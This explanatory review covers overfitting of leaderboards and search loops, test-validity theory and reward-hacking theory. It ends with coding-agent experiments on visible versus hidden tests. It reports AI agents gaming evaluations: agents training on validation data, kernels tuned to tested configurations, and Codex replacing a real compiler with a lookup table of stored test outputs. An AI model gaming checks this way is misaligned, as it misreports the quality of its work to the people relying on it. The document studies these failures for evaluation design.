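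Scores run from 0 to 1 and each announcement needs a rise of about η, so there can be at most about 1/η announcements. A list of when the announcements came and what they were contains everything the entrant learned. Few such histories are possible, and each one fixes in advance what the entrant would submit. Ordinary statistics therefore apply to each history, and adding up the chances of error across all histories gives an upper limit on the overall chance of error.

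With a well-chosen margin, the announced best score stays within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, up to a constant and with high probability, whatever strategy the entrant uses. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n). The guarantee covers only the best score, not the quality of the other submissions. It is also loose: for n = 10,000 questions and k = 400 submissions, the bound is about 0.11 before the constant, which is more than the six points the attack gains. But the bound hardly grows with k, while the attack's gain keeps rising.

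In practice the Ladder did better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tried a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a significance test, and attacked it by submitting random answers to a test with 4,000 hidden labels. Ordinary scoring became strongly biased as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce among that many random lists of answers. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

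An entrant with several accounts weakens the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same should apply to a company that runs ten loops in parallel against one test and lets them share results.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, protect the test set with noise and a budget. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, needs two samples from the same population: a training set, which the analyst can study freely, and a holdout set, which only the algorithm sees. For each query, such as the accuracy of a new model, it does the following:

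1. It computes the average on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, adding a little random noise to the comparison.
2. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, the model has probably overfitted the training data. The algorithm returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a budget B.
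4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise is large enough that replacing any one holdout item would barely change the probability of any answer, a property known as differential privacy. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual items and can't fit a model to them.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all answers given before the budget B runs out are within a chosen tolerance of the truth. If queries were not chosen adaptively, the holdout would need a number of items proportional to the logarithm of the number of queries. Adaptivity multiplies this by roughly √B, ignoring constants and a slowly growing factor. Analysts can therefore make a very large number of queries, provided few of them expose overfitting.

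Their experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, with 10,000 attributes that had no relation to the labels. An analyst who kept the 500 attributes that looked most predictive in the training set, after checking them against the holdout, got a model that scored over 63 per cent on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent. Thresholdout removed this overfitting, and in a version where some attributes did predict the labels, it still let the analyst find a good model. The noise and threshold in these runs were smaller than the proof requires, so the experiment supports the method but doesn't test the guarantee.

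Both remedies deal only with the sampling of items, so they can't help against a doctored clock, which would also shorten the measured time for every list in the holdout.

### What happened in human competitions

The worst case seems to have been rare among people. Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, randomly splits each test set into a public part, used for the scores entrants see during the competition, and a private part, used to determine the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The scores matched closely in almost all of the 34 competitions scored on plain accuracy. In the four largest competitions, public and private scores differed by at most about one percentage point among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should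 be worst.

The largest of these received 35,247 submissions, scored on a public set of 249,344 items. If one entrant had submitted that many random answer lists to a yes-or-no test of the same size, the attack described above would have gained them about 12 points.

Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. The other four had very small test sets, such as a public set of 90 items or recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. They also found more small discrepancies than chance would explain, so some overfitting probably occurred, but too little to change the competitions' conclusions.

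Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had been using for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divide such a drop into three parts: adaptation to the old test items (overfitting), a difference between the old and new populations of images, and chance. Chance could account for only about one point.

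To separate the other two explanations, Recht and colleagues compared many models. If adaptation had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they followed the longest period of tuning on the old test, but they lost less than older models. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models' order hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. Their argument doesn't rule out equal overfitting in every model, but the Kaggle study makes that less plausible, because a random split leaves no systematic difference between the old and new items.

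One explanation for this record, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Other researchers have pointed out that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so there are fewer truly different candidates than submissions.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A more recent dispute concerns a leaderboard without a fixed test. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test many unreleased variants and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to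 the site.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured how much repeated submissions can raise a developer's best rating on Chatbot Arena. The same model, submitted twice under different names, received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing 10 variants raised the best rating by about 100 points, though elsewhere the paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants.

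LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of spread. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fall to zero as new votes came in. It added that the two ratings of the identical model had overlapping margins of error, that any company could test variants, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

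A gap of 17 points between identical models is ordinary noise, as LMArena says, but noise of that size is enough to inflate the score of a selected winner. Singh and colleagues report margins of about 20 points either way. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation is about 10, and the best of 27 identical variants would rate about 20 points too high. Fresh votes remove this selection inflation. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, still allows multiple private variants but marks a score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes.

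Fresh votes would not remove the effect of training on the site's questions, because new questions come from the same kind of users. Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent by using data from the site for 70 per cent of its training mixture. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the size of the gain on the live site remains unknown.

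### Why automated loops may differ

The reassuring record comes from particular conditions. Kaggle limited how often entrants could submit and told them only their total score, usually on thousands of items. An automated loop can submit far more often, and many loops get much more detailed feedback. A total score on 10,000 yes-or-no questions gives an entrant at most about 13 bits of information. If the grader instead marks each answer right or wrong, the entrant can submit one random list, reverse the wrong answers and score 100 per cent on the second submission.

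Small tests make the problem worse. With 25 yes-or-no items, 25 random submissions are enough for the majority vote to score about 79 per cent. Real tasks are harder to guess than yes-or-no questions, but search loops that test each candidate on a handful of cases use far fewer than the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues recommend.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) measured how feedback affects AI research agents. On eight datasets, agents running on Claude Opus trained models for up to several hundred rounds and saw only a total validation score. Performance on a separate holdout tracked the validation score closely throughout. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well, and their validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 percentage points on the five classification tasks. Most tasks had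 5,000 to 50,000 validation items, which made the conditions similar to Kaggle's.

Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the holdout result. Some of these tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of access to the examples. But the agents often cheated by training on the validation examples, which they could not have done if they had seen only a total score.

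They attribute the good behaviour in the first experiment to successful strategies being short. A fresh agent that received only a 32-token description and the training data came within 5 per cent of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A description that short can hold little detail about individual validation items. The explanation seems plausible for training recipes, which mostly combine familiar choices, but less so for programs, where a single line can check for a particular input.

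In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied such programs. Three language models rewrote code for graphics processors and received speed and correctness results for every tested configuration after each round. Of 53 winning versions that were at least 5 per cent faster on those configurations, 16 did not show such a gain, or gave wrong results, on a configuration kept out of the search. Nine of the 16 had been tuned to the tested configurations at the expense of others, while in two the hardware left no room for improvement. The held-out configuration often differed in kind from the tested ones, so these failures combine adaptation to the tested configurations with what Recht and colleagues would call a difference in population.

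Gallego also proves that a loop making k comparisons on N test items can inflate its score by on the order of √(k/N), even if it learns only which candidate won each comparison. The proof assumes candidates that can recognise the items and behave differently on each. Bertran's agents received equally little feedback and did not overfit, so the kind of candidate matters as well as the number of queries. In only ten rounds, one of Gallego's loops produced a program that ran 2.1 times as fast as the original in the tested mode but about a third as fast in the other.

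## Theory: what the evaluator omits and what it rewards by mistake

A company that tests each rewrite on thousands of fresh lists runs little risk of rewarding programs that fit particular lists, but it may still be measuring the wrong thing. If its test lists are all in random order and its customers' data arrive nearly sorted, more random lists won't show how a program handles the customers' data. If the evaluator ignores memory, a rewrite can use ten times as much without lowering its score. These are problems of validity, which psychologists have worked on since the 1950s because they too want to measure things that nobody can observe directly.

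### What counts as evidence of validity

The easiest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with an outcome everyone accepts. For example, an employer can give applicants a test with wooden blocks and see whether the scores predict their later work. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with tests for which no such outcome exists, such as tests of anxiety. Sweating palms and friends' ratings give some information about anxiety, but neither is anxiety itself. Cronbach and Meehl called a postulated attribute of this kind a *construct*. A program's ability to sort any list quickly is also a construct, because nobody can run the program on every possible list.

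A construct gets its meaning from a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations, which Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*. To validate an interpretation of the scores, an investigator derives predictions from the network and checks them. This is fairly easy for the sorting program. Its running time should grow with the length of the list, because a longer list takes more time to read. The saving should also appear on a second machine, and a trace of the program should show it moving numbers around. A program that returns stored answers fails this last check even on the five lists for which its output is correct.

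Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough limits on a test's validity. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the tester's definition of creativity excludes, and at 0.60 with a laboratory task that needs some creativity. Squaring the correlations gives shares of variance, so at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant and, more tentatively, at least 36 per cent reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity therefore lies between 36 and 84 per cent.

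Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske added a further requirement in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They argued that measures of the same thing by different methods should agree (*convergent* evidence), while measures of different things should not agree too closely (*discriminant* evidence). They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the score. In one set of animal data, much of the score came from the apparatus. Hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at 0.48 with hunger measured with an activity wheel, while hunger and thirst, both measured with the wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each wheel measure correlated with itself on a retest.

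Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" researchers had extracted from language models' benchmark results were often stand-ins for model size.

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two measurements made by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measurements made by methods as different as possible. Running the same timing script twice is at the reliability end. Timing a sixth list is slightly closer to the validity end, though it uses the same clock. Timing a new list from a separate machine is closer still, because both the items and the clock are different.

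Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence that they are right, because judges who all see the same distorted input can agree perfectly about it (Caban 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*). Many evaluations of AI agents don't report even chance-corrected agreement. Of the 55 papers in Caban's survey, which was not a random sample, 26 omitted it.

### Too narrow and too broad

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, named two main threats to validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means the test is too broad, so its scores also vary with things other than the construct. Messick thought both were present in every assessment. The sorting evaluator has both, since it leaves out memory use and its scores respond to changes in the clock.

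Irrelevant variance can lower a score as well as raise it. A history test written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores too low for their knowledge of history. Similarly, a timer that includes a program's start-up time penalises a rewrite that starts slowly but sorts long lists much faster. The loop discards that rewrite, and the company never learns about the faster sorting.

The opposite case, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness, is the closest match to an exploit. It occurs when clues in a question's format let some people answer correctly without the ability being tested, or when they are already familiar with the material, like a musician who has practised the piece set for a sight-reading test. A program that recognises a stored list by its length and first few numbers benefits from both clues and familiarity.

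People can disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematics, which might not belong in a test of mathematical knowledge but does belong in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. Likewise, tuning a rewrite to one model of processor is a legitimate improvement if the company owns only that model, but an exploit if it plans to sell the program to everyone.

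### Validating the conclusion, step by step

For this reason, measurement theorists don't describe a test as valid in itself. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", wrote Cronbach and Meehl. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a procedure. The person who wants to use a score writes out the argument that leads from the score to the conclusion, and then checks whether each step is plausible. Suppose the company reads a score of 1.25 as "deploying this rewrite will cut our sorting time by a fifth". That conclusion needs at least four steps:

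1. The timer recorded the time that the program really took.
2. Another run would give about the same result.
3. The speed-up on the test lists holds for the other lists that the company sorts.
4. The company's working machines behave like the test machine, and nothing else it cares about has become worse.

Evidence for one step doesn't support the others. For example, a thousand reruns help establish the second step but not the first. The first step alone is enough for a more modest conclusion, that the rewrite ran faster on these five lists on this occasion.

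Caban proposes calculating an evaluation's overall validity by multiplying the validity of its stages. If three stages retain 70, 80 and 75 per cent of the valid signal, 42 per cent remains. This is a useful warning about long chains of stages, but Caban presents it as a heuristic rather than a theorem.

An argument can also omit a step. Messick criticizes an earlier example of Kane's on these grounds. The example is a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions, but not whether a total score should let strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another. The doctored clock undermines the first step above, which many people would take for granted and never write down.

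In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that the word "validity" now covers two separate questions, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. An evaluator's score can likewise measure a program's speed accurately even if the program needs too much memory to be worth deploying.

### Why a correlation of 0.995 guarantees little

The usual evidence for an evaluator is that its scores agree with quality on a sample of ordinary candidates. Consider a loop that improves written explanations, with a language model as the judge. The judge's score is quality plus padding, where padding means the points it gives for length and confident phrasing. Among ordinary explanations, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and padding, which is unrelated to quality, has one of 0.1. The correlation between score and quality is

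1 / √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

Padding accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance in scores, and most people would be delighted with such a judge.

Now suppose that a search can add 2 units of quality and 10 units of padding. The score rises by 12, and 83 per cent of the rise is padding. The correlation did not predict this because it depends on how much padding varied in the sample, not on how much a search can add. Ten units is 100 standard deviations of ordinary padding, and nothing in the sample had close to that much.

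Quality rose in that example. Now suppose each unit of padding also obscures some of the content and lowers quality by 0.3 units. Padding still raises the score by 0.7 per unit, so the search adds all 10 units. The score rises by 9 and quality falls by 1, which leaves the explanation worse than the one the search began with. The correlation among ordinary explanations is still 0.995.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, defines reward hacking in terms of a *proxy*, a reward that correlates with the true reward under some starting policy (a rule for choosing actions). Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the starting policy did. Only the second version of the example meets this definition, although in the first version the company sees a gain of 12 and gets only 2.

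### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but a plan with a higher proxy reward is never worse for the owner than one with a lower proxy reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. Roughly, a proxy is unhackable only if the details it omits together matter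 no more than any single detail it includes.

Precise evaluators rarely meet this condition. A timer that can distinguish programs a millisecond apart is unhackable only if everything it doesn't measure, including memory use, matters less to the company than a millisecond of running time, at least when candidate programs can combine speed and the unmeasured qualities freely.

The safe proxy also stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, half of the time, earns 0.5 from the attic-and-bedroom proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the less valuable robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of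 the two rewards is constant.

The proof is short when the agent can toss a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow. Take a policy that is best on both rewards and one that is worst on both, and consider the mixtures of the two produced by coins of every possible bias. Any other policy matches one of these mixtures on the true reward and one on the proxy. If the two matching mixtures have different biases, a mixture with a bias halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair of rewards is hackable. In an unhackable pair, the two biases must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies the same way.

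This result doesn't apply to a loop that compares a finite number of programs. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always a non-constant, unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. But that doesn't mean an evaluator made of a timer and five lists is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements that a search would almost certainly never meet, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* considers only the policy that optimising the proxy produces, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict. Skalse and colleagues also say that a hackable evaluator won't necessarily be hacked. Since nearly every realistic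 evaluator is hackable in their sense, the result removes hope of a general guarantee but doesn't help choose between two evaluators.

### Effort follows the score

Economists have a theory of which qualities suffer. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and showed that pay tied to the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the model to AI benchmarks. A designer sets the weight of each test item, and a developer then decides how much to spend on improving each one. With a single item, the best weight is

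v = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how cheaply the developer can improve it, s is the noise in its score and r is the developer's dislike of risk. If w, x and r are all 1, the best weight is 0.8 when s is 0.25 and only 0.2 when s is 4.

The same model also covers a quality that the designer can't measure. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, there is no noise, and each unit of improvement in the measured one lowers the other by half a unit. The best reward weight on the measured quality then falls from 1 to 0.5. If the loss is a full unit, the best weight is zero.

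This remedy can't be applied directly to a search loop, because halving the weight on speed halves every score and leaves the same program ranked first. The company has to weaken the search instead, by trying fewer candidates or stopping earlier.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use the multitask model to argue that reward hacking is inevitable. They assume that work has several qualities, that the evaluation leaves out at least one, that the agent has limited effort, and that its effort responds to the evaluation. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score, rather than the owner's real goals, drives the agent's behaviour. A quality that is worth w to the owner and earns r from the evaluator has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluator omits the quality, r is 0 and the weight is only (1 − λ)w.

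Their first proposition is that the agent puts less than the ideal amount of effort into every omitted quality. The omitted qualities have the lowest effective weight relative to their true value. If one of them received at least its ideal amount of effort, every measured quality would receive more than its ideal amount, and the total effort would exceed the budget.

The proposition shows that some loss occurs but not how large it is, and the loss can be small. For example, an agent might divide its effort between two equally valuable qualities, each with output that grows with the square root of effort, while the evaluator rewards one at its true value and omits the other. An even split would be best. With λ at 0.5, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into the rewarded quality, and the work loses about 5 per cent of its value. With λ at 0.9, it puts in 99 per cent, and the loss is about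 23 per cent.

The paper's other claims have weaker support:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Omitted qualities get less effort than the ideal | Proved, if the ideal gives every quality some effort |
| As an agent gets more tools, the evaluation covers a share of qualities that falls towards zero | Proved, if pairs of tools create new qualities and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools |
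| Hacking therefore becomes worse without limit | Asserted, with a gap in the proof |
| An index shows which measured qualities get too much effort | False as stated |
| Better coverage and better-aligned goals make each other more valuable | Supported only by an intuition |
| Above some level of capability, an agent starts to degrade the evaluation | Conjecture |
| Above that level, a more capable agent can leave its owner worse off | Conjecture |

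The result about tools comes from counting qualities. Suppose that each tool adds one quality, that the interaction between tools adds another for half of all pairs, and that the evaluator can test two qualities per tool. With 5 tools it covers all 10 qualities. With 50 tools it covers about 15 per cent, and with 500 under 2 per cent. The count treats every interaction as worth testing, but many may hardly matter. Wang and Huang's conclusion that hacking keeps getting worse also requires harm to rise steadily as coverage falls, which their first proposition doesn't establish.

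The index divides a quality's effective weight by its true weight. A value above 1 does not always mean that the quality gets too much effort, though it is supposed to. For example, if three equally valuable qualities have indices of 10, 1.1 and 0.5, and effort has square-root returns, the second gets about 1 per cent of the effort instead of the ideal 33 per cent, because the first gets nearly all of it.

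In Wang and Huang's model, a single overall score that weighted every quality as the owner does would produce the ideal division of effort, so the harm comes from missing or mistaken weights. This result contradicts their argument that a single score does not solve the problem because it gives only one dimension of feedback.

The two conjectures concern an agent that makes its work harder to assess because doing so earns more reward than improving the work. Wang and Huang give a partial argument for a threshold but have not verified one condition the argument requires. They exclude changes to the evaluator's code, so even a proof would not cover the doctored clock.

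Keeping tasks secret may help when an evaluation omits some of what matters. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society if it leaves some tasks out. If the evaluator draws tasks at random and in private, a developer who thinks any task might appear has a reason to improve at all of them, including some that the evaluator has never thought of. This benefit depends on the developer's beliefs, so it could extend to a language model that guesses what else the evaluator might test, but not to a loop that makes random edits and responds only to the scores it has received.

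Private tasks also leak through repeated use. Truong and colleagues show that the loss is at most 4B·m/(m + F), where B is the largest possible difference in score on any task, m is the number of task observations so far and F is the total number of tasks. Since no loss can exceed B, this limit is informative only while m is below a third of F. The limit rises with m, but that doesn't prove that the loss does.

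### Five predictions

These ideas and those about chance error and repeated testing predict different failures with different signs. Psychologists say a group has *restricted range* when its members hardly differ in the quality a test measures, as is the case late in a search.

| Measurement concept | Predicted failure | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliability | Part of the winner's lead is luck | The lead shrinks on a rerun of the same test |
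| Restricted range | The score stops separating candidates as they become alike | Two runs agree on the ranking of early candidates but not of late ones |
| Omitted content | Unscored qualities suffer where they compete with scored ones | Memory use, or speed on nearly sorted data, gets worse as the score rises |
| Irrelevant features | The search adds whatever the evaluator rewards by mistake | Adding the feature alone raises the score, and winners contain more and more of it |
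| Item exposure | Candidates come to fit the items in use | Gains are smaller on fresh items of the same kind, and the gap widens with more rounds |

The first two predictions are numerical and could easily be wrong. If reliability among the current candidates is 0.8, winners that scored 10 points above average should score about 8 points above it on a rerun. If they score 10 or 5 points above it instead, the reliability figure or the assumptions behind it are wrong.

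If item exposure inflates scores, newer models should lose more than older ones on a new test. This prediction has failed at least once, when Recht and colleagues found that the newest ImageNet models lost less. It should be limited to conditions such as a small test, detailed feedback or candidates that can recognise individual items.

The theory's claim about omitted content is hard to refute as it stands, because Wang and Huang's first proposition compares the agent's effort with an ideal that nobody can observe. A neglected quality can improve and still fall short of that ideal. In the 80–20 example, a tenfold increase in total effort also raises effort on the omitted quality tenfold. Wang and Huang suggest a better test, giving the same model more tools and checking whether qualities outside the evaluation deteriorate, but they report no such experiment. The company can make its own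 prediction specific by naming memory use before the search and measuring it afterwards.

The prediction about irrelevant features is the least informative, because anything that raises the score without improving the target is construct-irrelevant by definition. The concept therefore fits every exploit once somebody has found it, but can't rule any out beforehand. The two labels also overlap. Special-casing is underrepresentation if the fault is that five lists are too few, and irrelevant easiness if the fault is that a program can recognise them. Cronbach and Meehl warned against this kind of after-the-fact explanation in 1955: "Rationalization is not construct validation." They required a fresh body of data for any interpretation revised to fit the old results.

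To make a real prediction, the company must list suspicious features in advance, measure how much each one raises the score by itself, and estimate how much of it a search could add. In the padding example, this would have identified the problem before the search began. An experiment on model judges, described later, tests forecasts roughly like this. The method only covers features that someone listed.

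### Examinees who can rewrite the test

One objection to applying test theory here is that it was developed for pupils sitting exams. Unlike a pupil, a search loop may be able to edit the questions, slow down the clock, and take the test 10,000 times and submit the best result.

Testers do have long experience of people who adapt to a test, though. Cronbach and Meehl discuss experiments that gave the same questionnaire with two different instructions, to tell the truth or to look good to an employer. A large change in scores limits what the questionnaire can show. They also cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, who held that a test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but has poor validity if coaching raises only the scores. Running a search loop resembles very persistent coaching, so the company can apply Gulliksen's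 comparison by testing the original program and the winner with a measure that the search didn't use.

Exam boards also have practical defences. They retire questions that too many people have seen, lock up the answer keys, and look for answer sheets on which someone has changed an improbable number of wrong answers to right ones. The software equivalents are fresh test lists, hidden answers and checks for altered files.

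Coaching is a good model for special-casing and padding, where the candidate finds a weakness in the questions or the marking. It is a poor model for the doctored clock because the number no longer comes from the measurement procedure. Exam boards rely on locks and supervision to prevent this kind of tampering, and the company must do the same.

Coaching changes pupils only to a limited extent, so a test that worked on last year's pupils will probably work on this year's. A search, however, can produce programs unlike the familiar ones, as in extremal Goodhart, and the company then has to check its evaluator again on the new programs.

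## Experiments: search loops scored on visible and hidden tests

A company can check whether its winning program is really better by scoring it on tests that weren't used in the search. Several experiments from 2026 apply this check to coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code with little supervision. In most of them, the score on the visible tests overstates the quality of the final program, sometimes by half the scoring range. The reason is harder to establish, because a program can fail a hidden test whether the agent gamed the visible ones or couldn't do the job.

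### Thirty programs with two sets of tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 30 programs. These range from a reader for JSON, a common data format, to the core of an operating system; the reference versions are about 1,500 and 110,000 lines long. For each program, the agent receives a written specification, starter code and a set of visible tests, 59 on average, which mostly check one feature at a time. A hidden set, 93 tests on average, checks features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests cover selecting rows, joining two tables and grouping results, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The agent can read in the specification that users will combine features, and the reference program passes both sets.

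Zhao and colleagues measure the "reward hacking gap", which is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. They reason that a program that meets the specification should pass both sets, so any gap means the agent has gamed the visible tests.

In each run, an agent writes the code and an outer loop decides which version the agent should work on next. Zhao and colleagues compared three loops. AIDE, which was developed by the researchers' employer, Weco AI, keeps a branching tree of versions and extends the most promising one. Linear repeatedly asks the agent to improve its latest version, and returns the last. Autoresearch follows Karpathy's rule of keeping the best version so far. The researchers made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, and used several models with OpenCode.

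Most combinations of agent and loop passed nearly all the visible tests but scored much lower on the hidden ones. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under all three loops. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE, so no loop is a safe choice for every agent.

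The 90th-percentile gap rises by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly, since the fit has an R² of 0.21.

### Exploitation or inability

Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that less capable models "tend to reward hack more". The results don't show this. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so each model's gap is roughly 100 minus its hidden score. A larger gap is therefore almost the same thing as a lower score on the harder tests, and weaker models would score lower on those even if they never exploited anything.

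A large gap can arise without any exploit. Suppose each feature works in 90 per cent of the situations that hidden tests might create, including the one covered by its simple visible test. The program then passes every visible test, but it passes a hidden test that combines five such features with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the gap is 41 points. With ten features per test, the gap is 65 points. This could also partly explain why the gap grows with program size, if larger programs have more parts that must work together.

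Other evidence in *SpecBench* helps separate the two explanations. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the finished programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Many more programs failed on unusual inputs or had features that worked separately but not together. In one database program, the code for grouping couldn't find columns that the code for joining had created. The program passed every visible test but only about 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent was not deliberately hacking.

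They also added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had neglected combinations only because the visible tests didn't cover them, this should have closed the gap. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth 9 points. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, which suggests the agents couldn't build the combinations even when the visible tests covered them. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

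The most telling case is a compiler that no search loop had tuned to these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it earlier, under continuous human supervision, and had checked it against a standard collection of over 900 C programs. It passed 97.8 per cent of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures came from 61 hidden tests that contain invalid programs, which a compiler should reject and this one accepted. Zhao and colleagues present the 14.5-point gap as reward hacking under human guidance. It looks more like construct underrepresentation, because the standard collection contains only valid programs and so didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

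Most of the gap between visible and hidden scores probably comes from programs that do the easier part of the job and fail at the harder part. The cause makes little difference to a company deciding whether to use such a program, because the visible score overstates its quality either way. It does affect the remedy, because better tests can stop an agent from returning stored answers but won't enable a weak model to write a compiler.

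Reading the code is a better way to count exploits than relying on hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several detectors on programming problems that were easy to cheat on. A language model judging the agents' work caught the clear cases very well, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

### What a longer search adds

Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at every step, and it never reliably went away. If unfinished work were the only cause, more search should eventually have closed it. With AIDE and Linear, the typical gap rose late in the search, and the worst gaps often grew. With Autoresearch, the typical gap stayed fairly flat.

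An experiment shows that the search did harm only if the hidden score falls. A rising gap between the visible and hidden scores is weaker evidence, because the gap is zero when a program fails every test and tends to grow as soon as the program starts to work.

The hidden-test score fell in at least one run on the C compiler. Codex, working under AIDE, first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The resulting "compiler" recognises a test program, looks up its output and emits code that prints it. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected it over the real compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests. Any loop that keeps the version with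 the best visible score would have done the same.

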